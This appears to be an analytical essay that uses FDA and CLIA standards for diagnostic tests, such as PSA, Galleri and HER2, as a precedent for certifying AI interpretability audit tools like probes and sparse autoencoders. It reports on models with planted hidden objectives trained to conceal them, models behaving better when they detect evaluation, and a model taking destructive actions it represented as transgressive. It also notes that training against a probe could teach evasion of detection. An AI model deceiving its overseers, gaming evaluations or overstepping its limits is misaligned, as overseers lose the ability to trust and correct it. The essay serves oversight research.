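# Regulatory Evidence Standards for Diagnostic Tests as a Precedent for Certifying AI Audit Tools

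## Diagnostic tests, interpretability audits and what it means to certify each

A diagnostic test examines a patient's sample, often blood, to help a doctor decide whether the patient has a disease. An interpretability audit examines the internal computations of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to judge whether the model has some concerning property, such as a tendency to deceive its users. In both cases, people act on a reading of something they cannot see directly. The United States has spent decades working out when to trust a diagnostic test, partly through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and partly through a separate law on laboratories. Governments are only now beginning to ask when to trust the tools that AI auditors use.

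### How a blood test reaches a patient

In the United States, the FDA regulates blood tests as medical devices. Its *Overview of IVD Regulation* defines "in vitro diagnostic products", or IVDs, as reagents, instruments and systems for diagnosing disease from human specimens. The agency sorts them into three classes according to how much control it thinks they need. According to an FDA presentation, about 45% are in class I and are generally exempt from review before sale. About half are in class II, where the maker often has to show that the new test is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market. The remaining 5% or so are in class III and need full approval.

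Drawing blood does little harm, so the danger of a blood test comes almost entirely from its errors. The FDA therefore ties the safety of a diagnostic product to how false negative and false positive results affect patients' health. In this sense, a test is unsafe if it misses a cancer or leads to surgery on a healthy person.

Once the FDA lets a test onto the market, a different law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), governs the laboratories that run it. CLIA requires a laboratory to hold a certificate before it accepts human samples. According to FDA's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issues the certificates and inspects laboratories, the FDA sorts tests by how complex they are to perform, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provides research and technical standards.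 Laboratories that perform only the simplest tests, such as some pregnancy tests and certain glucose tests (CMS, *CLIA Program & Medicare Lab Services*, 2024), face few requirements. All others must meet standards for their staff, their quality control and their performance on samples whose true values only an outside organiser knows.

The FDA evaluates the test itself, while CLIA regulates the laboratory that performs it. CMS's *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) states that the CLIA programme does not address a test's clinical validity, meaning how accurately it identifies or predicts a patient's condition. A well-run laboratory can therefore perform a worthless test correctly, and a good test can still give wrong results if the laboratory is careless.

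Some tests go through only the laboratory check. A laboratory may design, make and use a test in-house, and for about half a century the FDA generally chose not to enforce its device requirements against these laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). By January 2024, the FDA and CMS considered this a hazard. *FDA and CMS Statement* (Shuren and Hughes, 2024) says the FDA knew of such tests that could have led doctors to overtreat or undertreat heart disease and to give cancer patients the wrong therapies. It also rejects expanding CLIA to cover the problem, arguing that CMS lacks the expertise to establish whether tests work.

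The FDA tried to close the gap in May 2024 with a rule that extended its definition of diagnostic products to cases where "the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" (FDA, 2025). A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025 because it exceeded the agency's authority. The FDA did not appeal and restored the old wording that September. AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, had joined a coalition that opposed the rule on the grounds that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care (AABB, *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*, 2025). In *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, the law firm Haynes Boone warns that the surviving exemption covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, manufactures and uses.

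A patient in the United States can still receive a result from a test whose clinical validity no federal agency has reviewed. In July 2026 CMS and the CDC asked the public how laboratories establish the performance of tests that the FDA has not cleared. The request lists clinical validity among the characteristics that laboratories might need to establish, according to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). An AI developer that builds its own audit tool, keeps it in-house and runs it on its own models is in much the same position as a laboratory that develops its own test.

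### What a test has to show

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is a good example for learning the vocabulary because it does very well on one kind of evidence and poorly on another. PSA is a protein that prostate cells produce. The test measures its level in a man's blood, usually in nanograms per millilitre, and a high level raises suspicion of prostate cancer.

Analytical validity concerns only how accurately and consistently a test measures. If the laboratory reports 5 nanograms, the true concentration should be about 5, and a second run on the same blood should give about the same figure. The FDA assesses this by looking at the test's bias and imprecision. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) lists differences in day, operator, instrument, reagent batch and laboratory as factors that can affect such a measurement. The PSA test performs well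 on analytical validity, and the National Cancer Institute's *Prostate Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* counts objectivity and reproducibility among its attractions.

Clinical validity is how well a measurement indicates disease, and PSA is an imperfect indicator for two reasons. Benign prostate growths can raise PSA levels and cause false alarms. According to CancerQuest, many men with early-stage cancer also have no raised level. Better chemistry would not fix either problem, because the blood does contain the amount of PSA measured.

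Clinical utility is the hardest of the three to establish. The National Academies define it as evidence that a test improves measurable outcomes and adds value compared with managing patients without it. That comparison is essential, and a randomised trial is the best way to make it. In the largest American trial of PSA screening, researchers assigned 76,693 men to regular screening or usual care between 1993 and 2001. After seven years, the screened group had 22% more diagnoses of prostate cancer. After almost 17 years, it had 333 deaths from the disease and the usual-care group had 352, a rate ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08). That interval is compatible with either a modest benefit or a slight harm.

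The trial is weaker evidence against screening than those figures suggest, because 86% of the men in usual care had a PSA test at some point, and only 41% of men with a level above 4 nanograms had a biopsy within a year. Randomised trials of PSA screening have produced conflicting results, and the National Cancer Institute concludes that the evidence is insufficient to say whether screening reduces deaths. It does find solid evidence of harm, including the treatment of cancers that would never have troubled the patient. The value of a reproducible and widely used test can therefore remain uncertain after decades of study.

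Certifying a diagnostic test requires first stating its intended use, which is the formal statement of what the test measures, in whom, and for what purpose. An archived fact sheet, *Prostate-Specific Antigen (PSA) Test*, records that the FDA first approved the PSA test in 1986 to monitor prostate cancer in men already diagnosed with it. The National Cancer Institute's *The Prostate-Specific Antigen (PSA) Test* describes a further approval, for helping to detect cancer in men aged 50 and older alongside a physical examination. Both uses measure the same protein in the blood, but a rising level in a man with known cancer supports a different inference from a single raised level in a man who feels well. Regulators treat the difference as substantial. According to NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for In Vitro Diagnostics* (2024), a company that proposes a new intended use may need one of the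 FDA's more demanding routes to market.

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the true condition. For prostate cancer this is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue to examine under a microscope. Biopsy is a good standard, but doctors tend to order it for men with suspicious test results, so a study that relies on routine biopsies will undercount the cancers that the test missed. A biopsy can also show that a man has cancer without showing whether the cancer will harm him. An autopsy study cited by the National Cancer Institute found undetected prostate cancer in nearly 60% of men over 80.

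Two ratios then describe the test's accuracy against that standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In an invented example, 100 men in a group of 1,000 have prostate cancer, and a test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 men without it. Its sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and its specificity is 810/900, or 90%. Moving the cut-off from 4 nanograms down to 3 would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

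Sensitivity and specificity alone do not give a patient the probability that a positive result is correct. This probability is the predictive value, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if the test stays the same. In the group above, 170 men test positive and 80 of them have cancer, so a positive result is correct 47% of the time. When the same test is given to 1,000 men of whom only 10 have cancer, it flags 8 of the 10 along with 99 healthy men, so a positive result is correct about 7% of the time.

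### What an interpretability audit is

A large language model is a neural network that processes text in small pieces, or tokens, through a long series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns from it, and nobody can read what it has learned directly from the activations.

Most tests of AI models avoid this difficulty by looking only at behaviour. Testers ask the model questions and judge its answers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such safety measures are not robust to a model with deceptive aims, which might answer well precisely when someone is testing it. An interpretability audit adds evidence from the activations of the model under examination, called the target model. Its tools fall into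 a few families.

Probes are the interpretability tools most like the PSA test. Researchers collect activations from examples with known answers, such as honest statements and lies, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. They then apply the classifier to activations from new text and compare the resulting score with a threshold. Researchers used early probes to study linguistic questions, such as whether a layer's activations carried information about sentence length or grammar. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. For example, a model summarising a crime novel presumably represents lying somewhere in its activations without lying itself.

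A dictionary of learned features works without labelled examples. The usual method, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large collection of directions, or features, such that a sum of only a few of them approximately reproduces any given activation:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, each d is a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers look at the texts that make a feature strong and name it, for example, "flattery" or "legal language". These names are interpretations and can be wrong. By mid-2024, researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters.

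The newest family describes activations in words. An activation oracle is a second model that takes activations from the target model and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) questioned such an oracle five times at each position in the text. Prose readings are convenient for an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether two of them agree than whether two numbers do.

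Suppose a developer suspects that its assistant covertly opposes AI regulation, and the assistant denies it when asked. An auditor runs fifty ordinary prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and looks up the strongest features in the dictionary. A feature that earlier work had labelled "lobbying" is active in conversations about cooking. The auditor then asks the model about a pending bill in several ways and finds the answers slanted.

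The three kinds of validity apply fairly easily to this case. Analytical validity depends on whether the feature tracks lobbying and whether it would appear again with fifty different prompts. The counterpart of clinical validity is whether such a reading is associated with hidden opposition to regulation or also occurs in models that have none. To establish utility, the developer would have to compare its decision with the one it would have made by only talking to the model.

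### Models with a known hidden behaviour

The difficulty is the reference standard. No procedure comparable to a biopsy can settle whether an auditor was right about a suspected hidden aim in a deployed model. Researchers therefore train models to have a concerning behaviour, so that they know the true answer, and then test whether an auditor can find it. These models are usually called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, though "planted-behaviour model" is a more direct description.

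In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective. Later researchers adopted several of its methods. One plants a behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since in that role it may reveal what it has learned to conceal as an assistant.

Larger tests followed, including AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues started from an openly available language model and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some copies on thousands of sample conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious model had shown it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour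 when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it.

The FDA expects most makers of diagnostic tests to use samples from real patients, sometimes with a few carefully chosen artificial ones to fill gaps. Auditing research relies mostly on the equivalent of artificial samples, which are models in which researchers have planted a behaviour. It has very few naturally occurring cases in which anyone knows the truth, and a tool that finds planted behaviours may not find those that training produced by accident.

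### The question for audit tools

In *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered the FDA's review of products before sale and its database of adverse incidents as models for holding AI systems to account, and weighed them against the likely burden on developers. That discussion concerned the AI systems themselves. An audit tool is used to examine those systems, so it resembles a blood test more closely than a drug.

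AI auditing also has a version of the split between product and laboratory. An audit tool can be sound even if the auditor using it is not, and vice versa. A government that decided to approve auditors would still have to decide how their tools will be checked.

The evidence required before an audit tool's result counts in a decision to train, release or withdraw a model should probably depend on the decision, as it does for the two uses of PSA. A tool that wrongly clears a model before release puts the public at risk, while one that wrongly condemns a model already in use harms the developer and everyone who depends on the model. A false alarm during training may lead to no more than a few days of extra investigation. But if the developer responds by training the model until the alarm stops, that training may teach the model to evade detection.

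## Stating what an audit tool is for and which decision it informs

The evidence an audit tool needs depends on the decision it informs, so somebody has to write that decision down before anyone tests the tool. For a diagnostic test, the intended-use statement does this by naming the analyte (the substance measured), the population, the purpose and the user. Changing any of the four makes a new claim, as with PSA.

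### How the wording sets the evidence

The haemoglobin A1c test estimates a patient's average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Doctors had used it for decades to monitor people with known diabetes before the FDA first allowed one to be marketed for diagnosing the disease in 2013. Suppose a laboratory's instrument always reads half a percentage point too high. This does little harm in monitoring, because the error cancels out when the doctor compares each reading with the patient's earlier ones. In diagnosis, however, the doctor compares one reading with a fixed threshold of 6.5%, so everyone whose true level is between 6.0% and 6.5% would be wrongly diagnosed with diabetes. A maker that wants to market its test for diagnosis therefore needs much stronger evidence about bias.

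The user matters as well. In 2012 the FDA approved an oral-swab HIV test for home use. Untrained people using the home version detected about 92% of infections, whereas trained staff using the professional version had detected more than 99%.

Screening is usually the hardest purpose to support, because few of the people tested have the disease and even a small false-positive rate keeps the positive predictive value low.

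An audit tool has counterparts to all four elements. The analyte is the property the tool reads from the activations, the population is the set of target models, and the user is the auditor. The purpose might be choosing transcripts for a person to read or clearing a model for release. If researchers have tested a probe on only one version of one model, in English, and only the people who trained the probe have run it, their evidence supports a claim only about that version, that language and those people.

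### Who asks for which claim

A maker can claim analytical validity, clinical validity or clinical utility for its test, and different bodies ask for each.

The FDA usually asks for analytical and clinical validity. Its effectiveness regulation requires a device to give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. The agency accepts accuracy against a reference standard as evidence of this for most diagnostic tests. In 2014 it approved Cologuard, a stool test for bowel cancer, after a study of about 10,000 people in which the test found 92% of the cancers that colonoscopy confirmed. The FDA did not require a trial showing that Cologuard prevented deaths.

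Most demands for evidence of utility come from those who pay for tests or recommend them. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, covers only care that is "reasonable and necessary". The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, grades screening by its net benefit, and private insurers generally have to cover services that earn one of its top two grades. Medicare nevertheless proposed to cover Cologuard on the day the FDA approved it. Earlier randomised trials had already shown that checking stool for blood reduces deaths from bowel cancer, so the maker of a new test only had to show that it detected the disease at least as well as the older tests.

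Decades of trials link early detection of bowel cancer to fewer deaths, but no comparable body of trials links finding an AI model's hidden objective before release to less harm afterwards. Showing that an audit tool is accurate would therefore not establish that using it reduces harm.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to make a similar complaint about their own field. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a position paper, review 28 cases in which systems scored well on benchmarks and disappointed in use. One is the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals used to warn of a dangerous reaction to infection. It had performed strongly in internal validation, but in practice it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection says little about how often it occurs.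 Their definition of utility is still helpful. They define it as a change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measures of the person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions, and "before" can mean the same person working without the system. For an audit tool, the person is whoever makes decisions about the target model.

### Companion diagnostics

Companion diagnostics carry the narrowest kind of claim about benefit. FDA guidance from 2014 defines them as tests that provide information essential for the safe and effective use of a particular drug. In 1998, the FDA approved the breast cancer drug trastuzumab alongside a test for HER2, the protein that the drug attacks. The trials enrolled only women whose tumours had a lot of HER2, and the women whom the test selected did better with the drug. This is direct evidence that acting on the test result helped.

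Those trials could not show what the drug would do for women with less HER2. A later trial of more than 3,000 such women found no benefit from adding trastuzumab. In 2022 the FDA approved a related drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, which uses the same antibody to carry chemotherapy to the tumour, for patients with advanced cancer and low HER2. A "low" reading is therefore a reason to withhold trastuzumab but can be a reason to give trastuzumab deruxtecan, so the cut-off is meaningful only for a particular treatment.

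Auditors could set cut-offs on a probe score in the same way, with a separate one for each action. A score high enough to justify an afternoon of reading transcripts may be far too low to justify withdrawing a product. The comparison is weak on treatment, because trastuzumab had a measured effect in the patients whom the test selected, whereas a developer that finds a hidden objective has no remedy with a comparable record.

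### A cancer test that detected cancers and missed its goal

Galleri is a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once in chemical marks on DNA fragments. Its maker, GRAIL, began selling it in the United States in 2021 as a laboratory-developed test. In England, GRAIL and the National Health Service (NHS) ran a randomised trial of the test. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result in September 2026.

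The trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and took their blood up to three times at yearly intervals. The researchers tested the blood of one half and stored the blood of the other half. People with a positive result went to hospital for the usual investigations. The researchers then counted how many people in each half were diagnosed with advanced cancer (stage III or IV) among 12 cancer types chosen beforehand. They had planned the trial around a reduction of about 20% in these diagnoses.

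The tested group did not have fewer people with an advanced cancer of these types. It had 706, compared with 688 in the other group (rate ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

The test did fairly well at detecting cancer. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri trial* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) found a specificity between 99.50% and 99.60% in each yearly round. Over the three rounds, 52% of the people with a positive result had cancer. Sensitivity was weaker, as the test caught only about 31% of all the cancers diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. An earlier study, which included people whose cancers doctors had already diagnosed, had put sensitivity at about 51%, so it fell considerably when the test moved to a screening population. Even so, Sasieni and colleagues counted 1,173 cancers found by screening in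 the tested group and 290 in the other.

The split between stages explains part of this result. The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers (341 against 394) and more stage III cancers (360 against 287). The test may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, which could help those patients without changing the combined count. The rate ratio for stage IV was 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.00. But the analysis plan ended formal testing once the main comparison failed, so the stage IV result is a reason for further study and cannot count as a success for the trial. The ratio for stages III and IV together also fell from 1.19 in the first year to 0.88 in the third, as one would expect if the first round had cleared a backlog of existing cancers, though the intervals for all the yearly ratios include 1.

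The tested group had 237 more cancers in total. Sasieni and colleagues could not tell whether the other group will develop the same cancers later or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble. They plan to compare deaths three and six years after the last visit, though they did not design the trial to be large enough for that comparison. GRAIL funded the trial and was responsible for the analysis, which makes the disappointing main result more credible but calls for some caution about the hopeful reading of the stage IV figures.

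Someone who knew only the detection figures could easily have expected a benefit. People could likewise expect a benefit from an audit tool that finds four times as many suspicious features as a tester finds by talking to the model. The extra findings might make releases safer, or they might add work without changing what is released.

The trial's design would transfer to auditing quite well. A developer could run an audit tool on every model, show the results to the decision-makers in a random half of cases and store the other results unread. But GRAIL needed about 140,000 people to look for a 20% reduction, and a leading developer releases only a handful of major models a year. Randomisation is more realistic for smaller, more frequent decisions, such as which transcripts to send to a human reader or which training runs to investigate.

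### When researchers can read an error and still not correct it

An interpretability experiment also found detection without benefit. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 400 descriptions of patients. Doctors had agreed that 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention and 256 did not. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, identified 65 of the 144 hazards in its written answers, a sensitivity of 45%.

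The researchers then trained probes on that model's activations. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The model's activations seemed to contain the information it needed even when its answer was wrong.

So they tried to correct the answers by changing the activations while the model ran, which researchers call steering. They tried four approaches:

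| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting named medical concepts in a model built around them | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same, with concepts chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting one layer towards its state in correct detections | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
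| Adding a direction that separates caught hazards from missed ones, at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method gained clearly more than it lost, and it left 76% of the errors in place. The results for named concepts are the most awkward for interpretability. Random concepts corrected more errors than the relevant ones did. Basu and colleagues also report that the relevant concepts worked best with the hazard concepts turned off, which should have made detection worse if those concepts worked as their names suggest.

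This study supports only a cautious conclusion, because the failure it reports may come from its particular sparse autoencoder rather than from the method. The autoencoder was trained on only 62,662 activations, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, far more than the handful that makes such a dictionary readable.

The probe's score may also partly reflect the style of the text. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases that a doctor wrote for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell doctor-written cases from real messages would already reach an AUROC of about 83%, though the reported 98.2% is well above that. Basu and colleagues also describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs, but they calculate it by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which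 are different quantities.

Even if all its figures are correct, the study shows less about audit tools than its title suggests. All four methods tried to correct the model's answer. The experiment did not test the alternative of sending each case the probe flags to a nurse. Similarly, a developer that receives a bad audit result can delay the release, investigate further or restrict who may use the model. Each of these actions needs its own evidence of benefit, and a failure of steering is evidence only against steering. Barez and colleagues leave open whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

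### Qualifying a tool instead of a product

Most of the FDA's work on tests concerns products that doctors use on patients, but two smaller programmes concern tools that companies use to gather evidence about other products. The Biomarker Qualification Program, which Congress wrote into law in 2016, covers measurable biological signs that companies use in developing drugs. The Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme does similar work for device makers and also covers patient questionnaires and laboratory or computer models.

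In both programmes, the FDA qualifies a tool for a context of use, a statement of how a developer may use the tool and for what purpose. In 2016, for example, the FDA qualified total kidney volume for choosing patients for trials in an inherited kidney disease. Patients with the largest kidneys for their age are likely to get worse soonest, so a trial that enrols them can produce a result sooner. The qualification does not cover using slower kidney growth as proof that a drug works.

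The MDDT programme can be just as specific. In 2024 the FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature that estimates the share of time a wearer spends in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Device makers may use it as a secondary measure in studies of devices that treat the condition by destroying small areas of heart tissue. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any company can rely on it within the qualified context without justifying it again.

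An audit tool's position is closer to this than to the approval of a blood test. A developer uses audit results to support a claim about another product, its model, and a regulator or an outside auditor may have to decide how much weight to give them. Of the two programmes, MDDT fits better, because under it the FDA qualifies a particular tool. When the FDA qualifies a biomarker, it accepts the biological quantity, and a company still has to show that its own assay measures that quantity properly. Audit tools have no agreed quantity to measure. MDDT's category for laboratory and computer models might also suit collections of models with planted behaviours, such as AuditBench, which could be qualified as test material.

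Biomarker qualification is an imperfect precedent for AI audit tools. Kidney volume means much the same in every patient, so one qualification can serve many drugs. A probe is trained on the activations of one model and must be retrained before it can be used on another. A regulator would therefore have to qualify the procedure for building and checking probes, and each developer would have to show that it had followed that procedure. A developer can also train a model, even by accident, until it scores well on a probe, whereas kidneys do not adapt to being measured. Qualification has also been slow. The FDA has qualified only a handful of biomarkers since the program began, and a process at that speed would struggle to keep up with tools that researchers replace every year.

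Some AI evaluators already define the context of their work with similar care. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its developer, Anthropic, released it. METR set out to assess whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to judge whether the model had particular alignment properties, which concern whether a model pursues the aims its developers want. METR also disclosed that it had ten business days of access for its capability tests and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Readers can tell from these statements which decisions the evaluation may inform.

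### Three statements for one probe

The following statements describe the same invented probe, which reads one layer of a model and scores how closely the activations match those of deliberately false answers. The narrowest statement concerns a tool for sorting work:

> Researchers at the developer use the probe to choose which English transcripts from version 1 of model M to read first. A low score is not enough to clear a transcript.

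This would need evidence that:

- repeated runs on the same transcripts give close scores, whichever trained researcher performs them;
- the score separates honest from false answers on topics outside the probe's training data, and does so better than a random direction;
- researchers who read the highest-scoring transcripts find more false answers per hour than researchers who read a random selection.

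The last item is a small test of utility, and a developer could probably complete it within weeks. A wider statement brings in a condition of the model as a whole:

> Trained auditors use the probe together with behavioural tests to help judge whether a release candidate from the M family has a hidden objective. A high score leads to further investigation, but a low score does not rule out a hidden objective.

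The auditors would need everything above for each model in the family. They would also need:

- sensitivity and specificity on planted-behaviour models that a separate team has built, along with ordinary models of the same family;
- results for several kinds of objective and several ways of planting them, including models trained not to disclose the behaviour;
- a stated assumption about how common hidden objectives are among release candidates, and the predictive value that follows from it;
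- a comparison of audit teams with and without the probe on the same models.

The probe's name and chemistry, so to speak, are still unchanged in the broadest version:

> Any qualified auditor uses the probe to establish that a large language model from any developer does not deceive its users. A low score supports release without further investigation.

This asks the probe to rule something out, so the miss rate becomes the most important figure. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 1% of deceptive models, a tester would need about 300 independent deceptive models and no misses at all. A perfect record on the 56 models in AuditBench would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 5%, and the true uncertainty would be larger because those models share 14 behaviours. The tester would also need:

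- results across developers, model designs and languages;
- evidence that a developer cannot train a model to score low while it continues to deceive;
- evidence that releases decided in this way lead to less harm than releases decided without the probe.

Nobody has evidence of this kind for any interpretability tool. But a developer that informally treats a probe flagging nothing as a reason to release a model is making something close to this claim.

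### Interpretability evidence in release decisions

Developers do not publish intended-use statements for their interpretability tools, but system cards, the reports that accompany new models, show some of the tools' uses. Anthropic's 2026 cards are the most useful here because several report interpretability work.

One use is to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to being under evaluation, suppress it and run the tests again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models, according to a summary of the model's card on allthings.how. Anthropic acknowledged that the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it. The result is hard to interpret without a control, because suppressing a direction can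 disturb a model in general ways. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, random changes altered many answers.

A team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to assess Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff could use it in agentic tools, which let a model act on its own. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the model's card, reports that the team ran about 12 lines of assessment and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviours only later, when it monitored staff use of the model. The team had very little time, and the summary does not separate the interpretability work from the other assessments, so I attribute the miss to the review as a whole.

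Interpretability can also change how a developer understands behaviour it has already observed. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. This makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation, so the developer needs a different remedy.

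Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its summary of alignment mainly on an automated behavioural audit and the monitoring of internal use. Analyses of the model's internals take up about four of the roughly 49 pages on alignment. They appear under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to tests of whether the model deliberately underperforms, which suggests that Anthropic uses interpretability chiefly to check its behavioural evidence. The card also raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

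Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results of any model so far on the automated behavioural audit, which covered thousands of simulated scenarios. It also names METR among the outside evaluators, though METR had expressly left alignment properties out of its report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate of misalignment risk at "low" and refers to a general risk report from August.

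One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, an examination of the actual training process, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability findings would mostly enter as part of the alignment assessment. The public record does not show how much weight they carried for Opus 5.5, or whether any finding could have stopped the release.

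The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised the same problem about biological risk scores when Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low, but objected that the biological risk scores had risen again and that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed its next threshold. For Opus 4.7, an intended-use statement would have had to specify, before the test, how large an increase in deceptive behaviour would delay the release.

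## Showing that the tool gives stable and specific measurements

An intended-use statement can name the score at which a developer will delay a release. That threshold is useful only if the tool gives roughly the same score when the measurement is repeated, and if the score responds to the property in the statement and to little else. For diagnostic tests, these requirements are part of analytical validity. For all but the simplest tests, CLIA requires laboratories to demonstrate analytical validity before they report any patient's result.

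### Verifying a test or establishing its performance

Under section 493.1253 of the CLIA regulations, the work a laboratory must do to check a test depends on where the test came from and whether the laboratory has modified it. A laboratory that buys a test the FDA has cleared or approved, and leaves it unmodified, only has to verify the manufacturer's claims by showing that it can obtain comparable results. A laboratory has to establish the test's performance from scratch if it modifies such a test, develops its own, follows a textbook method or buys a system whose maker supplies no performance figures.

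| Characteristic | Unmodified test | Modified or in-house test | Counterpart for an audit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verify | Establish | Whether the score tracks the property it is named after |
| Precision | Verify | Establish | How much the score varies while the target model stays the same |
| Detection limit | No requirement | Establish | The weakest signal that the tool can tell from none |
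| Interfering substances | No requirement | Establish | What else moves the score |
| Reportable range | Verify | Establish | The texts and scores for which the tool works |
| Reference interval | Check that it suits the laboratory's patients | Establish | The scores of ordinary models |

Almost every interpretability tool belongs in the third column. A team that copies a probing method from a published paper is following the equivalent of a textbook procedure, so it would still have to test its own version rather than rely on the paper's results. If a company one day sold a probe for a popular open model together with performance figures, an auditor who ran it on exactly that model might only need to verify those figures. If a customer had fine-tuned the model, the auditor would be using a modified test, because further training can shift the activations that the probe reads.

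CMS interprets "test" quite narrowly in its September 2025 instructions to inspectors. A laboratory must confirm that moving its equipment has not affected performance, and it needs separate figures for each device, even when it owns several of the same model. By that standard, probes on two neighbouring layers of one network would be separate instruments.

### Accuracy without a reference material

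A laboratory can establish accuracy by testing reference materials, by comparing its results with those of a reference method, or by splitting samples between its own method and a second one that others have shown to be accurate. To make a reference material, someone weighs a known amount of the substance into a solution, and an accurate test should report that amount. The regulations require laboratories that set their own calibration criteria to use materials traceable to a reference of known value "if possible", which implies that some tests have no such material.

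Nobody can put a known amount of deception into a neural network, and there may not be one right answer for the tool to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), cites theoretical work in which several different circuits (sets of components inside the network that together carry out a task) explain the same behaviour equally well. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, an operation similar to adding hours on a clock. The two studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly correct and that their experimental methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

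One response is to build networks whose mechanisms are known from the start. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so researchers know exactly which mechanism the network contains. The InterpBench test collection contains 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Lan and colleagues recommend that an interpretability method recover known mechanisms like these, where they exist, before anyone applies it to an opaque model.

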